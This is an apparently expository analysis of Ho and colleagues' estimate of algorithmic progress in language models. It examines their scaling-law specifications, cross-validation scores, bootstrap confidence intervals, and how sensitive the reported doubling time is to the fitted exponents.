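Early models often learned only from the benchmark's own training set, while later ones usually trained on much larger collections. This difference could bias the estimate in either direction. A benchmark's training set resembles its test text, so each token may be unusually useful, and a later model trained on general web text may look inefficient by comparison. GPT-2 is an example, since its training data excluded Wikipedia. Once developers included Wikipedia, scores on WikiText could improve sharply. In the experiment behind the table's second row, the perplexity of a model with 1.3 billion parameters fell from 8.27 to 5.59.

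Ho and colleagues sorted the models by which of the benchmark's datasets they were trained on. About 85 per cent were trained on the training set only, about 2 per cent on neither the training set nor the test set, and the remaining 13 per cent or so on both. Training on the test set can lower a model's loss without any better method, and this would exaggerate progress if it happened mainly in recent models.

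Refitting the equation to the 85 per cent gave a median doubling time of 5.7 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.7 to 12.6 months. Prior exposure to the test text therefore doesn't seem to explain the fast estimate. Training data could still differ within this group, because a model could have trained on other text as well.

### Better data or better use of data

The equation can't separate improvements in training text from improvements in how algorithms learn from it. Suppose better text multiplies the value of each token by exp(qt) after t years, and better algorithms multiply it by exp(ht). Effective data is then:

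D_eff = D·exp(qt)·exp(ht) = D·exp((q + h)t)

Only the sum q + h affects the predicted loss. With the NeurIPS coefficients, this sum is 1.27 a year, but q = 1.27 and h = 0 would fit as well as q = 0 and h = 1.27. More results of the same kind wouldn't separate q from h, because the date is the proxy for both trends. The problem affects nearly the whole estimate, since almost all progress in the preferred model comes through the data term.

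Gundlach and colleagues point out that perplexity depends on the test dataset, which makes it hard to compare training datasets. Adding Wikipedia articles to the training data, for example, may improve a model's WikiText score either because the articles are well written or because they resemble the test text.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing training datasets directly. Gundlach and colleagues cite one large comparison in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in compute efficiency, though the researchers who made the comparison claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. At an eight-month doubling time, a threefold gain equals about 13 months of progress and a tenfold gain about 27 months. Epoch AI's newsletter essay suggests that better data might account for most measured progress, in which case "algorithmic progress" would be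 a misleading name.

Patel and Han's 2026 experiment, described in OODA Loop's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, can separate the effect of the recipe from that of the training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of training text and a published recipe for building and training a model. They could then pair recipes and texts from different years, changing one while keeping the other fixed.

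## Which versions of the equation were compared, and how was one chosen?

Ho and colleagues considered 15 versions of the augmented scaling law, including Specification 7. They tried each version with six strengths of the L1 penalty, which gave 90 candidates, and measured how well each candidate predicted the losses of language models left out of the fit. They also scored five more equations for comparison only.

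Each version makes a different assumption about progress, for example that it is equally fast on every benchmark. Versions that include the date clearly predicted better than those without it. But most versions with a date scored about the same, so the choice among them depended partly on judgement.

### The specifications

| What varies | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Where progress occurs | 1: parameters and data; 2: data only; 3: parameters only |
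| Benchmark-specific rates of progress | 4: parameter rate; 5: data rate; 6: both rates |
| Benchmark-specific constants | 7: progress in parameters and data; 8: data only; 9: parameters only |
| Several benchmark-specific features | 10: constants and rates; 11: constants, rates and exponents |
| Equal progress in both loss terms | 12 |
| Architecture-specific exponents | 13: one pair for transformers, another for all other networks |
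| Exponents that drift with time | 14: drift is the only form of progress; 15: drift as well as the usual yearly rates |
| For comparison only | 16: no progress; 17: no progress, but architecture-specific exponents; 18: total compute in place of N and D; 19: a term for vocabulary size; 20: D adjusted for repeated passes through the data |

Every equation from specification 7 onwards has separate constants for each benchmark. A summary chart in the paper marks specifications 12 to 15 as lacking these constants, but the full equations include them.

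Specification 1 is the plain augmented law with six fitted numbers. Specification 11 lets all six differ across the three benchmarks, for 18 in total. Specifications 8 and 9 simplify specification 7, one by fixing α_year at zero and the other by fixing β_year at zero.

Specification 12 multiplies the whole scaling law by one time factor:

L = (A/N^α_param + B/D^β_data)·exp(−r(Y − Y₀))

Ho and colleagues call this version "Hicks-neutral", an economist's term for progress that raises output without favouring one input over another. Both loss terms shrink at the same yearly rate r, so effective parameters grow at a rate of r/α_param and effective data at r/β_data. With the preferred model's exponents (α_param = 0.083 and β_data = 0.030), effective data would grow almost three times as fast as effective parameters.

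Specifications 13 to 15 allow for innovations that change how quickly loss falls with scale. Earlier experiments had suggested that transformers and recurrent networks scale differently, so specification 13 gives transformers their own α_param and β_data. In specifications 14 and 15, the exponents change with the date:

α_param + α_rate·ln Y and β_data + β_rate·ln Y

### Leave-one-out cross-validation

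Adding coefficients to an equation can't worsen its best fit to the data used to estimate it. Judged on those data alone, specification 11 would beat specification 7 even if its eight extra numbers captured nothing but noise. Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids this by testing each equation on results it hasn't seen:

1. Remove one language model from the dataset.
2. Fit the equation to all the others.
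3. Predict the loss of the missing model and square the error.
4. Put the model back, repeat the procedure for every other model, and average the squared errors.

With 231 language models, each candidate is fitted 231 times, for a total of about 20,800 fits across the 90 candidates. A candidate's score is its average squared error, so lower is better. Specification 7's best score is 0.0468, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in the loss.

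Under this test, extra coefficients help only if they capture a pattern that also holds for the left-out model. Without a penalty, specification 11 has an error of 0.144, about three times that of most other candidates. Even the weakest penalty reduces its error to 0.046.

### The scores

The table gives each specification's best score across the six penalty strengths, in the order of the NeurIPS results. The preprint scores come from Ho and colleagues' March 2024 version.

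| Specification | Fitted numbers | Preprint score | NeurIPS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: benchmark-specific constants and rates | 14 | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| 13: architecture-specific exponents | 12 | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| 11: benchmark-specific constants, rates and exponents | 18 | 0.0510 | 0.0440 |
| 5: benchmark-specific data rate | 8 | 0.0500 | 0.0446 |
| 6: benchmark-specific rates | 10 | 0.0502 | 0.0452 |
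| 12: equal progress in both terms | 9 | 0.0490 | 0.0457 |
| 9: benchmark constants, progress in parameters only | 9 | 0.0493 | 0.0461 |
| 15: yearly rates and drifting exponents | 12 | 0.0486 | 0.0461 |
| 4: benchmark-specific parameter rate | 8 | 0.0511 | 0.0462 |
| 8: benchmark constants, progress in data only | 9 | 0.0487 | 0.0467 |
| **7: benchmark constants, progress in both** | 10 | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
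| 3: progress in parameters only | 5 | 0.0522 | 0.0473 |
| 1: progress in both | 6 | 0.0523 | 0.0476 |
| 2: progress in data only | 5 | 0.0537 | 0.0505 |
| 14: drifting exponents only | 10 | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| 17: no progress, architecture-specific exponents | 10 | 0.0641 | 0.0567 |
| 16: no progress | 8 | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |

The fairest test of the time term compares specifications 7 and 16, which are identical except that specification 16 has no yearly rates. Adding the rates cuts the squared error by about a quarter, from 0.0629 to 0.0468, and the typical error in perplexity from about 29 to 24 per cent. Specification 7 has the lower error at every penalty strength in both versions of the study.

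The equation can explain most of the variation among language models without a time term, though. Ho and colleagues report that specification 7 accounts for about 91 per cent of the variance in the omitted losses. Specification 16 accounts for about 88 per cent using only parameters, data and the benchmark. Better methods may still have contributed a lot, because an equation without a time term can attribute some of their effect to scale.

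Part of the improvement from including the date comes from the switch to transformers. Specification 17 has no time term but accounts for the network's design. It achieves more than a third of the improvement that the yearly rates bring, with an error of 0.0567. Adding yearly rates to specification 17 gives specification 13 and lowers the error to 0.0438, so the time coefficients measure more than the arrival of the transformer.

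Of the remaining comparison equations, specifications 19 and 20 score 0.0463 and 0.0456, both close to specification 7. The compute-only specification 18 scores 0.055. The paper's text still describes it as far worse than all the others, which was true in the preprint, where it scored 0.72.

### Progress in parameters or in data

Specifications 8, 9 and 12 make very different assumptions about where progress occurred. In specification 8, all progress is in the use of data, in specification 9 it is all in the use of parameters, and in specification 12 both loss terms shrink equally. Their scores are 0.0467, 0.0461 and 0.0457. Specification 7, which estimates the split between data and parameters instead of assuming it, scores 0.0468.

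The scores are so close because shrinking either loss term has nearly the same effect on the total. In the preferred model, a language model with the smallest N and D in the dataset has a parameter term of 2.47 and a data term of 2.21 in the reference year. Shrinking the data term by 3.7 per cent or the parameter term by 3.3 per cent lowers the loss by 0.082.

The two explanations differ slightly for a larger model. If N and D are both 1,000 times the minimum, the parameter term is 1.39 and the data term is 1.80. The same percentages now lower the loss by 0.046 and 0.067. The difference is 0.02 for each year of progress, which is less than a tenth of the equation's typical error. Small changes to the exponents could offset much of it.

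The preferred model attributes nearly all progress to more efficient use of data, but an equation that attributes all of it to more efficient use of parameters predicts slightly better. The scores therefore can't show whether the improvement was in the use of data or of parameters. In image recognition, by contrast, Erdil and Besiroglu found that progress mainly reduced the compute needed.

### The choice of specification 7

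Ho and colleagues acknowledge that specification 10 had the lowest error. They chose specification 7 because, in their view, it predicts essentially as well with fewer fitted numbers and gives one rate of progress instead of a separate rate for each benchmark. They say specification 7 has two fewer fitted numbers, but it has four fewer (10 instead of 14).

The argument about prediction was stronger in the preprint, where the two specifications scored 0.0486 and 0.0485. In the NeurIPS results, specification 10's squared error is about 10 per cent lower. The advantage is still modest, since the typical error in perplexity is about 23 per cent for specification 10 and 24 per cent for specification 7.

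The paper's text gives specification 7 a score of about 0.048 rather than 0.047. The higher figure matches a penalty strength of 0.0025, which Ho and colleagues give as the setting for their core model. Specification 7 got its best score at this strength in the preprint, but the worst of its six scores in the corrected results.

A single rate is easier to interpret than three. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 share a test text, so any difference between their rates in specification 10 would have to come from the language models that researchers tested on each benchmark, or from details such as their training data and vocabularies. But the NeurIPS scores also give some reason to doubt that one rate fits all the results, because giving each benchmark its own data rate, as in specification 5, improves on specification 1 by more than giving each its own constants does. The preprint scores suggested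 the opposite.

Specifications 8, 9 and 12 also give a single rate. They have nine fitted numbers and score at least as well as specification 7, so simplicity and accuracy alone would favour one of them. A better argument for specification 7 is that it contains all three as special cases, so it doesn't require deciding in advance how progress divides between parameters and data, a question the dataset can't settle.

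Ho and colleagues also write that specification 7 outperforms specifications 13 to 15. This was correct in the preprint, which has the same sentence, though the margin over specification 15 was only 0.0001. In the NeurIPS table, specifications 13 and 15 both have a better best score than specification 7. Specification 15 scores better than specification 7 at three of the six penalty strengths and worse at the other three, so the two are practically tied. Specification 13 scores better than specification 7 at all six and has the lowest average error of any specification.

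The choice of specification 7 matters less for the headline figure of about eight months, which pools results from several specifications.

### Architecture-specific exponents

Experiments also give some support to specification 13, which uses one pair of exponents for transformers of all ages and another for earlier networks. Gundlach and colleagues trained small networks of different designs and found different scaling exponents for LSTMs and transformers. When they replaced four components of a modern transformer with older versions, the exponent hardly changed.

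Specification 13's better score is weaker evidence for different exponents than it seems, because the equation has no separate constant for transformers. At the smallest N and D in the dataset, it predicts the same loss for a transformer as for an LSTM published on the same date, so it can only represent an advantage that grows with scale. If transformers were better by the same proportion at every size, specification 13 could approximate this with steeper exponents, and its predictions would improve. None of the 20 specifications gives transformers their own constant while keeping the exponents the same, so the scores can't show whether the advantage is fixed or grows with scale.

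Specification 13 would also complicate the result, since two sets of exponents produce one doubling time for transformers and another for everything else.

### Drifting exponents

Ho and colleagues conclude that gradual changes in the exponents contributed little to progress. They give three reasons: specification 14 predicts about as badly as equations that assume no progress, α_rate and β_rate are only about 0.001 to 0.01, and the usual yearly rates account for most of the progress in specification 15.

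The size of the coefficients is weak evidence because it depends on how the equation measures Y. The paper defines Y as the year. If Y is the calendar year, ln Y rises only from 7.607 in 2012 to 7.612 in 2023, and a coefficient of 0.01 changes the exponent by about 0.00005 over that period. Raising an exponent by 0.02 would take a coefficient of about 3.7, which the L1 penalty strongly discourages. If Y instead counts years from 1 to 12, a coefficient of 0.01 raises the exponent by 0.025, which is almost as large as the preferred model's data exponent.

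The calendar-year reading would explain a pattern in the NeurIPS scores. Specification 14 scores 0.051 without a penalty, well ahead of specification 16, but 0.063 or worse with any penalty. The drifting exponents may therefore have predicted badly because the penalty kept them from drifting. The preprint scores don't show this pattern, so the explanation is uncertain. A fairer test would measure time in years since 2012 and let the exponents change in proportion to it.

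### Noise in the scores

Small differences between scores mean little. When Ho and colleagues corrected their dataset, specification 7 fell from second to eleventh among the 15 candidates, while specification 13 rose from eighth to second. A chart in the NeurIPS paper ranks specification 7 fifth, so the chart and the table may come from different runs.

Scores can also jump when only the penalty changes. Specification 10 scores 0.0422 at a penalty strength of 0.0025 and 0.0464 at 0.005, a difference nearly as large as its lead over specification 7 in the main comparison. At the two strongest penalties, specification 7 is ahead. The jumps may occur because the fitting program settles on different solutions for similar problems, which can happen when an equation isn't linear in its coefficients. If so, taking the best of six scores favors some specifications by chance.

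The number of language models also limits precision. If the prediction errors are roughly normally distributed, an average near 0.047 over 231 squared errors has a standard error of about 0.004. Two specifications tested on the same language models share much of this noise, so the difference between their averages is probably less uncertain. The paper reports only the averages, but its code and data are public, so other researchers could calculate standard errors for the differences.

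Even with the limit of three language models per paper, the 231 results provide less evidence than 231 independent ones would. Ho and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.45 between the errors of models from one paper. For estimating an average, three such results are worth about 1.6 independent ones. The correlation also makes cross-validation too easy. When the procedure omits one model, the fit may still include two others by the same researchers, with similar training data and test settings. A flexible equation can fit the effects of these shared features and so score well on the omitted model. Omitting a whole paper at a time would prevent this.

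### Prediction and cause

Cross-validation can only rank the equations that researchers try. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual measure of algorithmic progress to economists' measure of productivity, which is the growth in output that measured inputs don't explain. The result depends on the assumed relation between inputs and output. As an extreme alternative, the paper suggests an equation in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. If compute stopped growing, further improvements in algorithms would eventually have no effect. None of the equations that Ho and colleagues compared has this form.

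A good score also doesn't show that a coefficient measures what its name suggests. In a case Whitfill describes, developers with better methods also tend to train on more data, so a large D is a sign of good methods. The fitted equation then attributes some of the effect of better methods to data. This can improve its predictions, because D is correlated with methods, but it distorts β_data and therefore the doubling time. Cross-validation would favour the distorted coefficient, since the omitted language models come from the same developers and follow the same pattern.

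The doubling time also applies to combinations of method and scale that are rare in the dataset. It implies that a developer in 2023 could match an old result with a tiny fraction of the original compute, but few people train such small models with the newest methods. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but they note that they don't directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain. An equation can therefore predict the omitted results well even though no one has tested the largest savings it implies.

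## How uncertain is the doubling time, and what do the intervals leave out?

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of around 2 to 22 months (1.7 to 22.5 before rounding). Efficiency would grow about 130-fold a year at the fast end and 1.4-fold at the slow end.

The interval comes from refitting several versions of the equation to random resamples of the dataset of 231 language models. It therefore reflects uncertainty from which models happened to be in the dataset and, to some extent, from the choice of equation. It doesn't reflect errors that all the resamples share.

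### The bootstrap

If researchers could collect many fresh datasets of language models, they could fit the equation to each one and see how much the doubling time varied. They have only one dataset, so the bootstrap draws new datasets from it:

1. Pick 231 models at random from the 231 in the dataset, putting each one back before the next pick.
2. Fit the augmented scaling law to this resample.
3. Calculate a doubling time from the fitted coefficients.
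4. Repeat the first three steps many times and sort the doubling times.
5. Take the 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90 per cent interval, or the 2.5th and 97.5th as a 95 per cent interval.

A typical resample contains about 146 different models, some of them more than once. If the result depends heavily on a few unusual models, it will vary a lot between resamples.

Ho and colleagues used 100 resamples for the doubling time. This is enough for a fairly stable median, but the ends of the interval depend on a handful of refits. The 5th percentile is roughly the fifth-lowest of the 100 results, and with unlimited resamples that value could easily turn out to be anywhere from the 2nd to the 9th percentile. The ends of a 95 per cent interval are even less reliable, since only two or three results lie beyond each of them. The paper gives the lower end for the preferred model as 2.4 months in one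 place and 2.6 in another, perhaps because the figures come from separate runs. This small difference changes the implied yearly gain from 32-fold to 25-fold.

Other studies of scaling laws often use more resamples. Besiroglu and colleagues used 4,000 to check Hoffmann and colleagues' constants. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) also used 4,000 for some of its fits, and adjusted the percentiles for bias. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) used 1,500. Some studies still use 100, including *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026). More resamples would make the ends of Ho and colleagues' intervals steadier, but wouldn't systematically narrow the intervals, because their width depends on the data.

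### Two uncertain rates and their combination

Ho and colleagues write that neither α_year nor β_year, the yearly rates at which the parameter and data terms shrink, differs significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level, although the growth of effective compute does. In the preprint, the 95 per cent intervals for α_year (−0.058 to 0.032) and β_year (−0.002 to 0.080) both include zero. The NeurIPS paper gives 90 per cent intervals instead, and the one for β_year, 0.017 to 0.082, excludes zero. The statement may still be correct for β_year, but only narrowly, because the estimate of 0.038 is 1.7 times its standard error and significance at the 5 per cent level normally requires a factor of about 2.

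The combination is less uncertain because the two estimates tend to err in opposite directions. When a resample gives a higher estimate of progress in parameters, less improvement is left for the data term to explain. The standard errors are 0.021 for α_year and 0.022 for β_year. If the errors were independent, the sum of the two rates would have a standard error of √(0.021² + 0.022²) = 0.030, nearly as large as the sum itself, 0.037, and about 89 per cent of resamples would give a positive sum. In a separate run of 1,000 resamples, 94.9 per cent did, because the errors partly cancelled.

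The 94.9 per cent figure doesn't establish Ho and colleagues' conclusion that the doubling time for effective compute is always positive. In 5.1 per cent of cases the sum was not positive, and the sum isn't the growth rate of effective compute, which is α_year/α_param + β_year/β_data. Because β_data is smaller than α_param, this formula gives the data rate almost three times as much weight as the parameter rate. The table uses the published exponents to compare three pairs of rates with the same sum.

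| α_year | β_year | Sum | Growth rate of effective compute | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 0.91 | 9.1 months |
| −0.001 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 1.25 | 6.6 months |
| −0.030 | 0.067 | 0.037 | 1.87 | 4.4 months |

The middle row is the published estimate, and the other two rows lie within the 90 per cent intervals for both rates. All three pairs of rates would reduce a typical model's loss by similar amounts each year, but their doubling times differ by a factor of two. The exponents also change between resamples, which can shrink or widen this gap. Even so, the poorly measured split between parameters and data probably accounts for much of the uncertainty in the doubling time.

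### The change from preprint to published paper

The table gives medians in months, with intervals in brackets. The aggregate estimate pools the bootstrap results from several specifications.

| | Preprint, 95% interval | NeurIPS, 95% interval | NeurIPS, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 8.4 (4.5–14.3) | 6.1 (2.4–14.8) | 6.1 (3.3–11.3) |
| Aggregate | 7.8 (1.5–17.6) | 7.5 (0.9–24.6) | 7.5 (1.7–22.5) |

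Ho and colleagues say the results changed because they rechecked the dataset and corrected errors, and because they pooled the specifications differently. The preprint pooled the ten combinations of specification and penalty strength that scored best in cross-validation, so the same specification could appear several times with different penalties. The NeurIPS paper includes each specification once, with its best penalty, to better represent the disagreement between equations. The chart of pooled results shows 13 of the 15 candidates, leaving out specifications 2 and 14.

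The new pooling can't have affected the preferred model, so that model's shorter doubling time and wider interval must come from the corrected data or the randomness of 100 resamples. Either the new pooling or the corrected data could have widened the aggregate interval, and the paper doesn't separate their effects.

The interval widened less between the preprint and the published paper than their abstracts suggest. The preprint's abstract gives a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months from the preferred model alone, while the published abstract gives the aggregate's 90 per cent interval of 2 to 22 months. The web summary by Ho and colleagues still gave the older range in May 2026.

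The published text also contains two labelling errors. It calls 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95 per cent interval, but the abstract and an appendix call it a 90 per cent interval, and another appendix gives the 95 per cent interval as 0.9 to 24.6. The 90 per cent label is almost certainly right. The legend in the chart of the main results swaps the medians, wrongly giving 6.1 months for the aggregate and 7.5 for the preferred model.

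The aggregate interval is better understood as the range of estimates this set of equations gives, with sampling noise included, than as a confidence interval in the usual sense. Pooling includes estimates from each specification regardless of how well it predicts, and the researchers chose which specifications to include. If they had added five close variants of one equation, the pooled estimate would have moved towards that equation's estimate without any new data.

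### The intervals as yearly multiples

Converting doubling times to yearly gains with the formula 2^(12/T) gives a different impression of where the uncertainty lies.

| NeurIPS estimate | Gain per year at the slow end | At the median | At the fast end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred model, 90% interval | 2.1 times | 3.9 times | 12 times |
| Preferred model, 95% interval | 1.8 times | 3.9 times | 32 times |
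| Aggregate, 90% interval | 1.4 times | 3.0 times | about 130 times |
| Aggregate, 95% interval | 1.4 times | 3.0 times | about 10,000 times |

Measured in months, the aggregate doubling time seems most uncertain on the slow side, because the upper end of its interval, 22.5 months, is 15 months above the median, while the lower end, 1.7 months, is less than 6 months below it. But when these doubling times are converted to yearly gains, nearly all the uncertainty is on the fast side. Over the nine years from 2014 to 2023, a doubling time of 22.5 months gives a total gain of 28-fold, and one of 1.7 months gives a gain of about 10¹⁹-fold.

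Ho and colleagues say there is reason to be sceptical of the fastest doubling times, which they report for transparency. The slow end of the range is more informative because, if the equations are roughly right, the data are hard to reconcile with gains much below 1.4-fold a year but do little to rule out implausibly large ones.

### Doubling times when growth may be zero

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, so when the growth rate is close to zero, small changes in it produce large changes in the doubling time. A growth rate of 0.1 a year gives a doubling time of 83 months, and 0.01 gives 832 months. At −0.01 the formula gives −832 months, meaning efficiency halves every 69 years. Growth rates of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost the same, but their doubling times fall at opposite ends of a sorted list.

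Five invented refits show how this distorts the percentiles:

| | Refit 1 | Refit 2 | Refit 3 | Refit 4 | Refit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate per year | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Doubling time in months | −41.6 | 41.6 | 13.9 | 8.3 | 5.9 |

The median growth rate is 0.6, which corresponds to a doubling time of 13.9 months. But the median of the five doubling times is 8.3 months. The refit in which efficiency fell has a negative doubling time, which sorts below the shortest positive one and makes progress look faster.

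Ho and colleagues refitted the equation to the 127 models that aren't transformers, to see how fast methods had improved apart from that one invention. The 90 per cent interval for the doubling time was −11.7 to 8.0 months, where a negative value means that efficiency fell. The refits outside this interval are the ones with growth closest to zero, because the doubling time gets longer as progress slows. The interval therefore leaves out slow progress, slow decline and no progress at all, while it includes rapid decline and infinitely fast progress. This means that 8.0 months isn't an upper limit on how long efficiency took to double. Efficiency fell in at least 5 per cent of refits, so this half of the dataset isn't enough to confirm that there was any progress. In the preprint, the same test gave a median of 8.8 months and a 95 per cent interval of −30.6 to 34.8 months.

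Ho and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in another check, which counted every token a model saw in training, including repeats, and assumed one pass through the data where papers didn't report the number of passes. The median doubling time was 1.7 months, with a 95 per cent interval of −7.3 to 20.2 months. They report that this version shows no statistically significant improvement in efficiency, so its short median isn't evidence of fast progress.

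A better method is to take percentiles of the growth rate and convert them to months at the end. Suppose the 90 per cent interval for the growth rate is −0.3 to 1.5 a year. The data are then compatible with a doubling time of 5.5 months or longer, with no progress, and with efficiency halving every 28 months or more slowly. The corresponding set of doubling times is unbounded and excludes only values around zero, which the non-transformer interval includes.

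Statisticians know this as a general problem with ratios. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains that when the denominator isn't significantly different from zero, a valid confidence set for the ratio has to be unbounded. Any method that always gives a bounded interval can miss the true value far more often than its stated confidence level implies. The ordinary percentile bootstrap is one such method, and Franz's simulations show it failing when the denominator is close to zero.

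Growth rates are also ratios, because calculating them means dividing by α_param and β_data. In the preferred model this division is much safer, because the 90 per cent intervals for these exponents, 0.058 to 0.102 and 0.020 to 0.050, exclude zero. For the full dataset, growth is also positive in nearly all resamples, so percentiles of the growth rate would give almost the same range in months as the published percentiles. The choice between the two sets of percentiles matters most for small subsets and weakly determined variants.

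### Models from the same paper

The basic bootstrap treats language models as independent, so its intervals are too narrow when models from the same paper have similar errors. The main analysis reduces this problem by including at most three models per paper.

Ho and colleagues also tried keeping all the models and estimating the correlation directly. In this version, the prediction errors of any two models from the same paper have a correlation of ρ, and errors from different papers are independent. The fitting procedure chooses the coefficients and ρ together to minimise:

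½ ln(det Σ) + ½ εᵀΣ⁻¹ε

Here ε is the list of prediction errors and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances. Suppose two models from one paper each have an error of 0.2 in the loss, and each variance in Σ is set to 1. If the errors were independent, the pair would add 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.080 to εᵀΣ⁻¹ε. With the estimated ρ of about 0.45, they add 0.055 if the errors have the same sign and 0.145 if they have opposite signs. A shared error may only mean that the paper used an unusual test setup. Opposite errors are stronger evidence that the equation is wrong about the difference between the two models, such as the effect of their sizes.

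Ho and colleagues describe this correlation as not very strong, but it greatly reduces how much information a large family of models adds. For estimating an average, the 14 OPT models count as about two independent results. The estimated rates of progress lose the most precision, because models from one paper usually have the same publication date, and comparing them can show the effect of scale but not of time. The precision of α_year and β_year therefore depends more on the number of papers than on the number of models.

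The bootstrap for this version resamples by cluster, keeping models from the same paper together. The median doubling time was 4.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.5 to 9.9 months, which Ho and colleagues consider consistent with their main result. The interval is only slightly wider in months than the preferred model's 3.3 to 11.3, but the implied yearly improvement ranges from 2.3 times to about 250 times, compared with 2.1 to 12 times for the preferred model. In the preprint, allowing for correlation between models from the same paper changed the median only slightly, from 8.4 months to 8.1.

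The 4.5-month figure is probably not a better estimate than 6.1 months. Its central coefficients imply that better methods made data 20 times as effective each year while parameters became 35 per cent less effective, which is hard to believe. The standard error of β_data is 0.041, twice the estimate of 0.020, even though 90 per cent of refits to resampled data put it between 0.011 and 0.034. A few refits must have given extreme values, which also affect the doubling time because its calculation divides by β_data.

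### Intervals that are too narrow

A bootstrap interval can also be far too narrow if the fitting program doesn't work properly. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best number of parameters grows in proportion to compute raised to the power a, where a = β/(α + β), and gave a confidence interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found this implausibly narrow for a study with somewhat over 400 training runs. Their own bootstrap, on the 240 runs they had recovered, gave a standard error of 0.018. The resulting 80 per cent interval is about 0.05 wide, 50 times the width of the original. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, matching the original precision would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, about 600,000 in total.

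The cause was the early stopping that had also distorted the original constants. Hoffmann and colleagues' program averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, which made the quantity being minimised so small that the program stopped too soon in both the original fit and the bootstrap refits. The coefficients barely moved from their starting values, so the refits agreed closely with one another, and the interval excluded 0.513, the value Besiroglu and colleagues got from a completed fit.

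Ho and colleagues' wide intervals show no sign of this fault, but a different fitting problem could still affect them. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show that very different coefficients can fit the same scaling data almost equally well. In a synthetic example, two sets of coefficients both had fitting errors within 1 per cent of the best possible. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei then searched four real datasets, including the one Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered, for alternative coefficients that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure. The alternatives' estimates of the compute needed for a target loss differed from one another by factors of 14 to 146.

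These factors apply to predictions made far beyond the data with an equation that has no time term, so they don't translate directly into uncertainty about the doubling time. Some of the disagreement also arose because the standard fitting procedure stopped before reaching the best fit. But Ho and colleagues' method has a similar weakness, because the compute saving it infers from a small improvement in loss depends on how slowly loss falls with scale. A bootstrap keeps only one solution for each resample, even if others fit nearly as well, so it can understate the ambiguity. It can also overstate the uncertainty if the fitting program settles on a poor solution in some resamples.

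### Errors that resampling can't reveal

A bootstrap interval would leave out some kinds of error even with a perfect fitting program and unlimited resamples. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that the bootstrap doesn't reveal bias from a poorly fitting model. If someone fits straight lines to resamples of data that follow a curve, the lines will cluster around the original line and all be wrong in the same places. More data will narrow the interval but won't correct this error.

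Resampling also doesn't remove errors in the dataset. For example, nearly every resample will contain results from before and after the switch to word fragments, so the equation will count any drop in perplexity caused by the switch as algorithmic progress. Resampling doesn't remove the selection bias that Whitfill describes either.

Pooling specifications accounts for some of the uncertainty about the equation's form, but only where the specifications differ. All 13 set the irreducible loss to zero and add a parameter term to a data term. If either assumption is wrong, the error could affect all of them, and the aggregate interval wouldn't reflect it.

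## How much does the doubling time depend on the form of the equation?

The doubling time depends on the form of the equation because the form affects how strongly loss seems to respond to scale. The weaker the response, the more compute it takes to match the same improvement in loss. In the equation that Ho and colleagues fitted, loss responds very weakly to scale, partly because they set the irreducible loss to zero.

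### The equation with a single input

Whitfill simplifies the augmented scaling law by assuming unlimited parameters and an irreducible loss near zero. Only the data term remains, and taking logarithms gives:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀)

Suppose the log loss of new models falls by s a year while the log of their training data grows by g a year. According to the equation, s = βg + β_year. Dividing by β and rearranging gives the growth rate of effective data:

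β_year/β = s/β − g

The same formula applies if the single input is compute. In an invented example, log loss falls by 0.10 a year and compute grows at a rate of 1.0 a year, or 2.7-fold. The estimated rate of progress then depends entirely on the exponent:

| Scaling exponent | Growth rate of effective compute from better methods | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.50 | 5.5 months |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 8.3 months |
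| 0.06 | 0.67 | 12.5 months |
| 0.08 | 0.25 | 33 months |
| 0.10 | 0 | no progress |

Raising the exponent from 0.05 to 0.06 makes the doubling time 50 per cent longer. This is because the formula divides by the exponent before subtracting g, the growth rate of compute. A 1 per cent rise in the exponent therefore lowers r, the estimated rate of progress, by about (1 + g/r) per cent. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute doubled about every six months, which makes g about 1.4 a year. The preferred model's central coefficients give an r of about 1.25 a year. At those values, a 1 per cent error in the exponent causes an error of about 2 per cent in r.

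The total yearly fall in loss is fairly easy to measure. Dividing it between scale and better algorithms is harder because, as Ho and colleagues point out, developers increased scale and improved their algorithms at the same time.

### Why the fitted exponents are so small

The preferred model's exponents are 0.083 for parameters and 0.030 for data. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated much larger exponents for Hoffmann and colleagues' law, 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data. The data exponents differ by a factor of 12.

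Ho and colleagues write that their exponents imply a loss roughly proportional to C^(−1/20). They compare this with an exponent of about −0.048 from Kaplan and colleagues and "around −0.3" from Hoffmann and colleagues. But the −0.3 figure describes how loss responds to parameters (N) or data (D) alone. The exponent for compute, when it is divided optimally between N and D, has magnitude αβ/(α+β). This is 0.178 with the refitted constants and 0.022 with the preferred model's, which is less than half of Kaplan and colleagues' value.

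Ho and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the range of their data. They plotted the Kaplan and Hoffmann laws together and found similar slopes in the middle of that range, where most of the models lie. The laws diverged clearly only below about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and above 10²² FLOP, so most of the data can't show which exponents are right.

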